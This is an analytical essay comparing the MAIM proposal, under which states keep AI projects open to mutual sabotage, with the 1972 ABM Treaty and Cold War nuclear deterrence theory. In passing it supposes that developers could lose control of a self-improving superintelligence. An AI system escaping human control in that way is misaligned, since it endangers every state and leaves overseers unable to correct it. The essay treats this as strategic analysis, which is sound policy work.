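# Keeping AI projects open to sabotage: the ABM Treaty analogy

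## The proposal to keep AI projects open to sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that are building advanced AI. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this expectation is supposed to keep it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

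Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states to leave their most advanced AI projects open to sabotage by rivals, and to agree with those rivals that none of them will fortify their projects. This departs from ordinary security practice, in which governments protect valuable weapons programs as well as they can. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Hendrycks announced the paper in a 2025 forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One commenter summarized the proposal as saying that China and the United States should "deliberately leave themselves open" to sabotage of their leading AI systems.

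Scholars still argue over the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the paper alongside critical work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and from RAND, an American policy research institute.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival's AI project

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument for MAIM starts with one of those tasks, weapons research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop "superweapons". They worry more about the pace of development than about any single weapon, because the leading state could keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone else.

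Some of those breakthroughs might undo nuclear deterrence, which depends on a second strike, meaning retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. In a Lawfare podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*), Hendrycks said that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, keep track of mobile missile launchers, or help to design a good anti-ballistic missile system. The 1972 treaty, which the argument uses as a model, was meant to prevent the last of these, a working missile defense.

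On this account, the most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI merely assists human scientists. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 human researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why he thinks a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

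The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a rival's recursion threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of its superintelligence. If it does, it can use the system against them, and if it doesn't, every state is in danger, including the rival's own allies. Hendrycks points out that three of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think developers might lose control of the process. The argument can still persuade a government that doesn't share that fear, as long as it believes that superintelligence is possible and that the rival might get it first. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure other governments. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for instance, that American assurances would comfort Russia.

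The next step is that threatened states will act. Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means, a maiming attack. They arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, an ordered list that runs from spying up to open war:

- espionage against the rival's project
- covert sabotage
- overt cyberattacks
- kinetic (that is, physical) attacks on data centers
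- broader hostilities, including threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI

They want each side to make its escalation ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. Hendrycks said in the interview that a kinetic strike would be extremely escalatory and probably unnecessary, because a state could disable a project by less drastic means.

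A state that foresees all this should be deterred from bidding for dominance, because it should conclude that the bid will fail. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece by authors of the paper, suggests that if China reached the edge of a recursion first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would presumably do the same if the Americans were ahead. Russia in particular has little to lose if every project is exposed to sabotage, because it has little chance of getting the technology first.

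Holding back still allows AI development. Hendrycks expects companies to keep competing as fast as they can, and states to compete in robotics, chips and drones. The activity to deter is the recursion itself. He and Khoja treat it as a red line, meaning an activity that a state says or implies will trigger a response.

The texts differ in how firmly they predict sabotage. Hendrycks's forum post says states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the corresponding sentence in the paper has them threatening to do so. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. The difference is large because an attack follows only if the threat fails. That attack would be preventive sabotage, meaning it would target a state that has not yet attacked anyone, to stop it from gaining a future advantage. Hendrycks,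 Schmidt and Wang deny advocating such attacks. They say they are describing incentives that states will have anyway and proposing ways to make those incentives less dangerous.

### Denial, punishment and hardening

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm greater than the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues use neither phrase, but their escalation ladder includes both. Disabling an AI project is denial because the state loses what it was building. Threatening non-AI assets, on the top rung, is punishment.

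This distinction explains why the proposal's supporters care so much about hardening, which covers any measure that makes an AI project harder to sabotage, such as burial, air defense, dispersal or stronger information security. Hardening weakens denial but leaves punishment roughly unchanged. Suppose a state moves its main data center into a mountain and cuts it off from outside networks. Its rivals can still threaten its cities or its economy, but they have lost the quieter options that a government might use without starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, "a dangerously unstable situation".

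So the case against hardening AI projects holds even if a hardened project can still be deterred, as long as hardening pushes rivals toward more escalatory actions.

### What the paper takes from the ABM Treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses the ABM Treaty in section 4.2, on how to maintain a MAIM regime. Hendrycks and colleagues write that mutual deterrence looked like a natural by-product of large nuclear arsenals, but the superpowers came to accept that it needed deliberate upkeep. Advanced defenses, especially missile defenses, could have upset the balance that kept either side from striking first. The two governments therefore worked to remain vulnerable to each other, an effort that culminated in the 1972 treaty.

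"Superintelligence Strategy" applies the lesson of the ABM Treaty to AI. Today a state that tries for a monopoly can expect its rivals to disable the project, and the paper argues that nobody should leave this condition to chance. It concedes that fortifying a massive data center would be extraordinarily expensive and unwieldy, but says that even a rumor that a rival was doing it could cause alarm. "Formal understandings" not to build such fortifications would help keep the standoff steady.

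This long paper discusses the treaty in only one paragraph, which doesn't define a fortification or explain who would check for one. The analogy is still important because it provides the historical precedent for the first of three measures that the proposal asks of states.

The advice against hardening covers information security as well as concrete and air defense. RAND has a five-level scale for protecting model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained AI system), and its top level, SL5, is meant to resist the most capable states. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks grants that SL5 would have benefits but calls it a "remarkably daunting task", and arguably much less crucial than SL3 or SL4, which he regards as the levels for keeping out non-state actors and insider threats. In the interview, he objected that security against superpowers would take many years and hurt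 competitiveness, partly because the leading laboratories employ many foreign researchers whom they would have to dismiss or put through security clearance. He also thought it would make things "less stable".

Hendrycks and Khoja later narrowed the recommendation, saying that states should avoid hardening their AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. This seems to leave room for a good deal of ordinary protection. They also see defiance as useful to rivals, because a state that hardens its project while refusing both transparency and negotiation reveals something about its intentions and spends money on protection that it could have spent on research.

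**Transparency.** States would use their ability to sabotage each other's projects as leverage to demand inspections. Inspections would help them distinguish a destabilizing project from a data center that runs everyday consumer services, so that no state attacks a consumer data center by mistake. Hendrycks compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states inspect one another from the air. He also hopes for inspection by AI systems that could read a project's code and report only whether the project complies.

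States would build large data centers far from big populations. Hendrycks calls this city avoidance, a term from nuclear strategy, where it meant aiming missiles at military bases instead of cities. If a rival disables a remote data center or the power plant beside it, a city should not lose its electricity too.

Only the three recommendations above involve a state accepting or arranging its own exposure to sabotage. The paper's other recommendations for keeping the standoff stable, including better cyber capabilities for disabling projects and controls on chip smuggling, would make a state more capable or more careful.

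### Exposed now, and exposed by choice

The proposal combines a descriptive claim with a normative one. The first is that advanced AI projects are now exposed to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer would rather spend on staying competitive.

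The normative claim is that states should keep their AI projects open to sabotage, or "visible and vulnerable" to each other, in Hendrycks and Khoja's words. This does not follow from the first claim, that the projects are exposed, just as a bank's broken lock is not a reason to leave it broken. The reason for staying exposed has to come from how each side's exposure affects the other side's fears.

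The two claims are in slight tension. If hardening is as impractical as the paper suggests, states give up almost nothing by renouncing it, and an agreement does little except quiet the rumors. If hardening becomes cheaper, an agreement would matter more, but governments would also be more tempted to stay out of it, because joining would mean forgoing protection they could actually have.

The paper calls MAIM the default, but in TIME its authors only "expect it will become the default regime". In the interview, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world "might be at later" and was not claiming that China currently thought in these terms. The moderator who promoted his forum post liked much of the paper but complained that it kept presenting things its authors wanted as things bound to happen. That seems fair. Hendrycks and Khoja say more clearly that the default is unstructured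 preemption, which the recommended measures are supposed to make steadier.

The ABM Treaty is relevant mainly to the normative claim, which is the focus from here on. It might show why two rivals would choose to remain open to attack when they had an alternative. Because the treaty concerned missile defense, it cannot show whether anyone can disable a data center.

The standoff is "not meant to persist for decades," according to the paper. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years," until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify better. Hendrycks also acknowledged in the interview that states might eventually let superintelligence go ahead on more agreeable terms, with clear sharing of the benefits or a multilateral arrangement, though only much later.

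The nuclear comparison is also limited, and Hendrycks and Khoja call it a "pedagogical parallel". Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff that MAIM's name alludes to, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They therefore reject the criticism that MAIM does not meet the conditions for MAD, such as a secure second strike or the ability to identify an attacker.

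This disclaimer protects the general argument better than it protects the passage on the treaty, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang borrow a specific policy from the nuclear case, an agreement between rivals not to defend themselves. The policy made sense in 1972 because each side feared that the other's defenses would weaken its power to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has a different reason to object to a rival's defenses, because it needs to be able to sabotage the rival's AI project before any attack has taken place.

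## The ABM Treaty and the case for leaving cities undefended

The theory behind the ABM Treaty is that a country can endanger itself by protecting its own cities. It starts from mutual vulnerability, in which each side can inflict harm that the other cannot prevent. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists, published an early and influential version in 1961. As Cameron (2025) explains in *Negotiating Primacy*, they feared that each side would start a war it did not want because it believed the other was about to attack. They wanted governments to choose and limit weapons so that striking first gained less and waiting cost less. Strategists call the result crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Among other measures, Schelling and Halperin's argument allowed for a ban on defenses that could shield an attacker from its victim's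 weakened retaliation.

### How a defense can reward striking first

Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and that a surprise attack by either would destroy all but 100 of the other's. One of them then builds a missile defense that can stop 90 warheads. The number that land on that country depends on who starts the war:

| | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
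| It waits, and the rival fires everything | 1,000 | 910 |
| It strikes first, and the rival retaliates | 100 | 10 |

The defense stops 90 warheads either way, but stopping them matters far more in the bottom row. A country hit by 910 warheads is no better off than one hit by 1,000. A hundred would still wreck most of its large cities, so without a defense its leaders have little to gain by striking first. Ten would be a catastrophe, but a frightened leader who thinks war is coming anyway might prefer ten to 910. The rival can work out that its opponent has a reason to attack in a crisis, which gives the rival a reason to fire before it loses its own missiles.

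The example depends on the first strike being very effective. If 600 of the victim's warheads survived, 510 would get through, and the defense would give nobody a reason to strike first. So the danger comes from a defense combined with accurate offensive weapons, which is why the theory also requires retaliatory forces that can survive an attack. The attacker would also have to trust interceptors that nobody had used in a nuclear war. A cautious leader might not take that risk, but the rival's planners can't count on caution and will tend to assume that the interceptors work.

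### Why defenses invite more missiles

The rival in this example can restore its deterrent by building more warheads. To get 100 through again, it needs 190 to survive a first strike. If one in ten still survives, it needs an arsenal of 1,900, so it must build 900 more warheads to offset a defense that can stop 90. It could also hide its missiles better or add decoys. In each case, the country with the defense has spent money on it and is about as exposed as before.

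Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, put real numbers on this argument in late 1966, in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy a missile defense called Nike-X. McNamara compared two versions, both with a thin defense of the whole continental United States. The lighter one added close protection for 25 cities and the heavier one for 50. He estimated American deaths, in millions, in an all-out war in 1976:

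| American defense | Investment | Soviets strike first, having built no extra missiles | Soviets strike first, having adapted | U.S. strikes first, Soviets having built no extra missiles | U.S. strikes first, Soviets having adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

McNamara thought that Soviet planners would care most about an American first strike, because that scenario tested their deterrent. The heavier defense would reduce the number of Americans killed in Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 5 million. He considered it a "virtual certainty" that the Soviet Union would act to reverse this. He estimated that 200 new mobile missiles would offset the lighter defense and 650 would offset the heavier one.

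McNamara's figures only partly support the claim, often made by advocates of the treaty, that offense was cheaper than defense. The cost of offsetting an American defense depended on how many deaths the Soviets thought they had to threaten. If 22 million was enough, they could spend one dollar for every four that the Americans spent. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. McNamara's conclusion therefore rested on his belief that the Soviets would spend as much as they needed to offset the defense.

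His table also partly supports the other side of the argument. Even after the Soviets had adapted, the heavier defense would save 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike. McNamara did not consider this a meaningful reduction in damage, but someone with less faith in deterrence might well have.

McNamara's own department was already reacting to a Soviet missile defense in the way he predicted the Soviets would react to an American one. The Soviet Union had begun building a defense around Moscow, which American intelligence expected to have 96 launchers by 1970–71. In response, the United States was speeding up or adding new missiles, including one with three independently aimed warheads. It had also spent about $1.2 billion on devices to help its missiles get through.

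Arms races also had other causes. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) that in 1962 McNamara advised President Kennedy to double the estimated requirement for nuclear forces. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the action-reaction theory as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, a later secretary of defense who supported arms control, complained that the Soviets built up whether or not the Americans did. Krepon still thinks the action-reaction pattern was real, and especially strong around 1970, when missile defenses and multiple warheads were both maturing.

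### The road to the treaty

The Soviet leadership first reacted to the case against missile defense with some disgust. In London in February 1967, British ministers asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to consider a mutual halt to missile defenses. According to American notes on the British record, held in the National Security Archive as *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive weapons because they cost less. He accepted that one side's defenses would lead the other side to build up its offense. But he predicted that if governments gave up defenses, they would spend the savings on more offensive weapons, and he said he would rather abolish nuclear weapons altogether.

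President Johnson tried again when he met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place for McNamara to meet Soviet officials. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused far more tension than missile defenses, and he wanted to settle Vietnam and the Middle East first. Johnson and McNamara assured him that they wanted to limit both offensive weapons and defenses. Over lunch, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, repeated the usual Soviet position that his country needed protection from American missiles.

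McNamara also faced pressure at home. In March 1967 he told senators that the country could afford a $40 billion defense but would gain no security from it because the Soviets would offset it, according to *U.S. Nuclear Power*, a press report in Papers Past. He made the full case in San Francisco on September 18, in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967). He said American security rested on "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a surprise attack. He claimed that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

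McNamara then announced a missile defense anyway. According to the summary in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he warned that a heavy American system would provoke a Soviet buildup, then confirmed a light one against China. Halperin, who by then had worked under McNamara, called the speech the most puzzling event in the story. His 1972 essay, *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, looks for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara had predicted that most Americans would at first want a defense simply because the Soviets were building one.

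McNamara later announced the system's name, Sentinel, at a briefing (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025). After protests against interceptor sites near cities, President Nixon replaced Sentinel in 1969 with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to defend missile silos. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began that November. By then the Soviets were close to matching the Americans in long-range missiles, and they could use the talks to seek limits on the American defense program. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, together with an Interim Agreement that capped the number of missile launchers.

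### What the two governments agreed

The treaty has sixteen short articles. The main terms, from the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), are these:

- Article I: neither side may deploy a missile defense of its national territory, or provide a base for one.
- Article III: each side may have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site may have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, within a radius of 150 kilometers.
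- Article V: neither side may develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
- Article VI: neither side may give other missiles or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles. New early-warning radars must stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward.
- Article XII: each side checks the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. It may not interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them.
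- Article XIII: a Standing Consultative Commission takes up questions about compliance, receives information that either side volunteers, and considers amendments.
- Article XV: the treaty has no end date, but either side may leave on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

The 1974 *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) cut the number of missile defense sites each country was allowed from two to one. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, while the Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota, finished the site in 1975 and closed it within months.

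The treaty's terms follow the theory closely. A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads. Defending a missile field was acceptable because it protected the ability to retaliate, which both sides were supposed to keep. The rules on radars delayed any nationwide defense, because large radars take years to build and a country would need many of them to defend its whole territory. The ban on mobile systems made it easier to count defenses by satellite.

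The treaty was also narrow. It did not limit building bomb shelters, defending against bombers, reinforcing missile silos, or hunting enemy submarines. Each government gave up one way of protecting its population but remained free to protect its weapons and leaders.

### Whether the superpowers chose vulnerability

Much of what the US and Soviet governments did at the time of the ABM Treaty does not fit well with the account in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which presents the treaty as the culmination of a joint effort to stay vulnerable.

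The largest discrepancy is in offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement capped launchers but did not limit multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States deployed them on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed on land in 1974. If each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and each missile carries three warheads, an attacker has 3,000 warheads to use against 1,000 silos. Cameron notes that Schelling himself recognized that capping launchers made things worse, because it limited the number of targets while the attacking warheads multiplied.

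In the example of the 1,000 warheads, the treaty kept the number of interceptors very low while each side worked to reduce the other's 100 surviving warheads. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce. The Soviets had more to fear from such attacks because, by American estimates, they kept 75 percent of their strategic warheads on land-based missiles in 1980, most of them in fixed silos. The United States kept only 24 percent of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines, which are much harder to find. Kosygin's prediction about where the money would go had proved fairly accurate.

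The political scientist Brendan Green generalizes from this record in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). Mutual assured destruction, he writes, implies that nuclear competition is pointless once both arsenals can survive an attack, yet the superpowers "don't appear to have believed it". The United States bought weapons suited to destroying Soviet missiles in their silos, planned for long nuclear wars, and sometimes sought missile and civil defenses for its population. Green allows that the ABM Treaty may be an exception to the otherwise meager results of SALT.

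His explanation is that the nuclear balance was delicate. A technical advance might have weakened one side's ability to retaliate, or at least its confidence in that ability, so both had reason to keep competing. Arms control helped the Americans choose how to compete. They were good at advanced technology and found it harder to get Congress to fund large numbers of weapons, so they accepted limits on quantity and competed on quality. In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a debate on the book, Fiona Cunningham highlights a remark by James Schlesinger, secretary of defense in the mid-1970s, who told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

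Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory that Green attacks, replies in the same roundtable that the American ability to retaliate was sturdier than Green suggests, and that the theory always allowed for vigorous efforts to protect it. He also notes that the officials in Green's documents rarely justified new weapons as a way to undermine Soviet retaliation. They tended to like the weapons because the United States was ahead in them. Glaser gives more weight to military politics. He quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who blamed the failure to ban MIRVs largely on a "common military interest" in keeping them.

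Glaser concedes that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable for much of the Cold War than the open literature had assumed, and that the Soviets may have had good reason to doubt whether they could retaliate in the future. Green and Austin Long had examined these Soviet worries in earlier archival work. If Green and Long are right, the stronger side was quietly eroding the mutual vulnerability that the treaty was meant to preserve.

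Cameron describes Nixon, who signed the treaty, as privately skeptical that mutual vulnerability created stability, and says he never used the term "strategic stability" in his speeches on SALT. Cameron's earlier book, *The Double Game*, draws on declassified conversations between presidents and their advisers. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), introducing the book, says that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all struggled to reconcile their personal convictions about the arms race with political pressures. On this account, Nixon signed because an agreement was the best he could get, and the theory had little influence on his decision.

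According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), Soviet planners hardly shared the American interest in holding the enemy's homeland at risk. The Soviet Union maintained a large civil defense program, which American hawks took as evidence that it expected to survive and win a nuclear war. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces how the Soviet missile buildup of the 1970s alarmed Americans and helped bring on their own. Its abstract, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), concludes that the Soviets had "neither a plan nor the capability to fight and win a nuclear war". Soviet leaders may therefore have accepted vulnerability more than Americans believed. But the treaty did not convince the Americans of this, and they armed themselves out of fear of Soviet intentions.

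Some critics rejected the policy on moral grounds. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, popularized the acronym MAD in the early 1970s to ridicule the idea that a government should deliberately leave its people open to annihilation. He thought a government should care more about saving its citizens than about being able to kill the enemy's. Kosygin had made a similar argument in London. A defender of the treaty can reply that missile defenses save no lives if the other side adds missiles in response, and McNamara's table partly supports this reply.

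The Soviet Union also violated the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although Article VI required new early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They did not admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty, and then agreed to dismantle it. The United States had detected the violation by national technical means, but the Standing Consultative Commission failed for years to resolve it.

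By that time the two governments had largely exchanged positions. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, aimed to defend against Soviet missiles, partly from space. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* describes how a dispute over testing its components in space dominated his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Soviets, who had once called it misanthropic to limit defenses, now argued for preserving mutual vulnerability. Cameron thinks they did so because they were falling behind in both accurate missiles and defensive technology, and mutual vulnerability would constrain the Americans. The Reagan administration also used the language of stability, but applied it mainly to Soviet weapons. If Cameron is right, a government's support for mutual vulnerability depends a good deal on whether it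 expects its rival to escape that vulnerability first.

There is still a reasonable case for the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with writing into law the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and with helping make possible later cuts in both arsenals. For thirty years neither side built a national missile defense, which removed at least one reason for each to add warheads. The spread of MIRVs doesn't change that, and neither do Nixon's private doubts, since an agreement can work even if the people who sign it don't believe the theory behind it.

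But in 1972 neither power had a defense that could stop a large attack, or good prospects of getting one soon. It is therefore hard to claim that they chose to be vulnerable when they had a real alternative. They agreed to stop spending on one way of escaping vulnerability that looked expensive and unpromising, and they kept looking for others.

### The end of the treaty and what remains in 2026

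President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal under Article XV on December 13, 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later. Bush wanted defenses against small attacks by states such as North Korea. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, construction began within days of the withdrawal at a missile defense site in Alaska that the treaty had prohibited.

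A new arms race did not follow immediately. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty reducing deployed warheads in May 2002, shortly before the withdrawal took effect, and New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550. These agreements are some evidence against the claim that offensive cuts depend on a ban on defenses. But the American system was small, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and posed little threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He had political reasons to describe them that way, but if McNamara was right, we would expect Russia to build weapons designed to get around defenses.

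Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the strategic missiles or missile defenses of the two largest nuclear powers.

President Trump changed American policy on defense in January 2025, when he ordered work on a shield, later named Golden Dome, against missiles from major powers as well as smaller states. The ABM Treaty would have forbidden both the national shield (Article I) and the space-based interceptors included in the plan (Article V). The administration at first estimated the cost at $175 billion. It is very doubtful that such a system could stop a large Russian attack, but Russian planners have the same reason to prepare for it that Soviet planners had to prepare for Nike-X.

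### Vulnerability to China

China is the most likely partner for the United States in an AI version of the treaty, but Washington has never openly accepted mutual vulnerability with it. This difference in how the United States treats China and the Soviet Union goes back to 1967, when McNamara defended vulnerability to the Soviet Union and announced a missile defense against China in the same speech.

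His figures explain why. A light defense would barely reduce the damage from a Soviet attack once the Soviets had adapted, but it looked excellent against the small force he expected China to have in the 1970s. He estimated that 25 Chinese missiles would kill 5 million Americans without a defense and none with one. With 75 missiles, a defense would reduce deaths from 10 million to 1 million. The case for accepting vulnerability had always depended on the rival being strong enough to overcome a defense, and China at that time was not.

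China is much stronger now. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. American administrations have spoken of strategic stability with China but have avoided saying that each country can destroy the other and that the United States accepts this. Some officials and analysts fear that saying so would encourage China to use conventional force, especially against Taiwan. Others worry that Japan and other allies would lose confidence in American protection.

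Glaser thinks denying the condition gains the United States little. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, he argues that even a country that could limit some of the damage could still lose far more than anything at stake in the dispute. It might gain a small bargaining advantage, but the outcome would depend much more on resolve and conventional forces. He cites an earlier study he wrote with Steve Fetter that applies this reasoning to China. Green expects more rivalry and warns that friction between the two countries may turn into nuclear competition.

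China also differs from the Soviet Union of 1972, which negotiated with an arsenal roughly equal in size to the American one. China's arsenal is still much smaller, and its government has refused to accept numerical limits while that remains so. A treaty on AI projects would not have to settle this dispute. But it would require the American government to accept in writing that its most valuable AI projects will remain vulnerable to Chinese sabotage, and the government has so far refused to give China a similar acceptance about American cities.

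## Cities, missiles and AI projects compared

The ABM Treaty left cities open to attack, following a theory that populations should be exposed and retaliatory forces protected. Whether that theory supports leaving an AI project open to sabotage depends on whether the project is more like a city or a missile.

### Why exposed missiles seemed dangerous

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the common belief that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter a nuclear attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. One journalist had claimed that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs could deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the Air Force scattered and sheltered the bombers extremely well, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. Surviving the attack was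 only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. It also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.

Wohlstetter's view, as The Defense Post (2024) summarizes it, was that the more exposed the American deterrent was to surprise attack, the more tempted the Soviets would be to gamble in a crisis. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he added that a force able to blunt a badly planned attack but unable to strike back after a well-planned one might suggest an intention to strike first. An enemy may well conclude that weapons unable to survive an attack are useful only for a first strike.

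In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) applied similar reasoning to arms control. He wanted governments to make retaliatory forces more secure and less dependent on firing quickly, even if that meant working with an enemy. He compared a standoff between two such forces to an exchange of hostages. By this reasoning, a weapon that could kill civilians but not hit enemy missiles was, oddly, more stabilizing, because neither side would be tempted to strike first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

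Schelling also noted, in *The strategy of conflict*, that worrying about surprise attack could reverse the usual answers about disarmament. If one missile in ten survives a first strike, a limit of 1,000 missiles leaves 100 for retaliation, while a limit of 200 leaves only 20, so the lower limit could be more dangerous.

### The AI project as a city

The best argument for comparing an AI project to a city is that a state can retaliate without the project. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticized MAIM. A commenter who defended the proposal saw no reason why sabotaging a rival's project would generally prevent the rival from sabotaging yours. The victim would still have its cyber units, spies and missiles. On this view, the data centers are the exposed cities and the means of sabotage are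 the protected retaliatory forces, so neither state can disarm the other by attacking first.

The data centers would also be valuable enough to serve as hostages. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, in extracts on the blog Isegoria (2026), describes living cities as assets and hostages that can be used to influence the enemy who owns them. A government keeps its data centers, its chips and the industry that depends on them if it avoids an intelligence recursion, but could lose them all if it starts one. Threatening an empty data center is also far more humane than threatening Moscow or Chicago.

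### The AI project as a missile

Destroying a city does not make the attacker safer, and the attacker can no longer hold that city hostage. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which succeeds when used, from the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve. The threat to cities relies on the power to hurt. Destroying an enemy missile is brute force, and so is sabotaging a project that is close to superintelligence. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about what superintelligence could do, a state that wrecks a rival's project removes a danger to itself, at least for a while, so it would have a reason to attack apart from deterrence.

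The rival also has a reason to attack early, because a missile is worth destroying only before its launch, and an AI project only before it produces something that can protect it. The owner can foresee this, so it has a reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping safety tests or by putting a half-finished system to work on its own defense. In further extracts on Isegoria, Schelling describes the worst military confrontation as one in which each side thinks it can win by moving first and will lose if it is slow.

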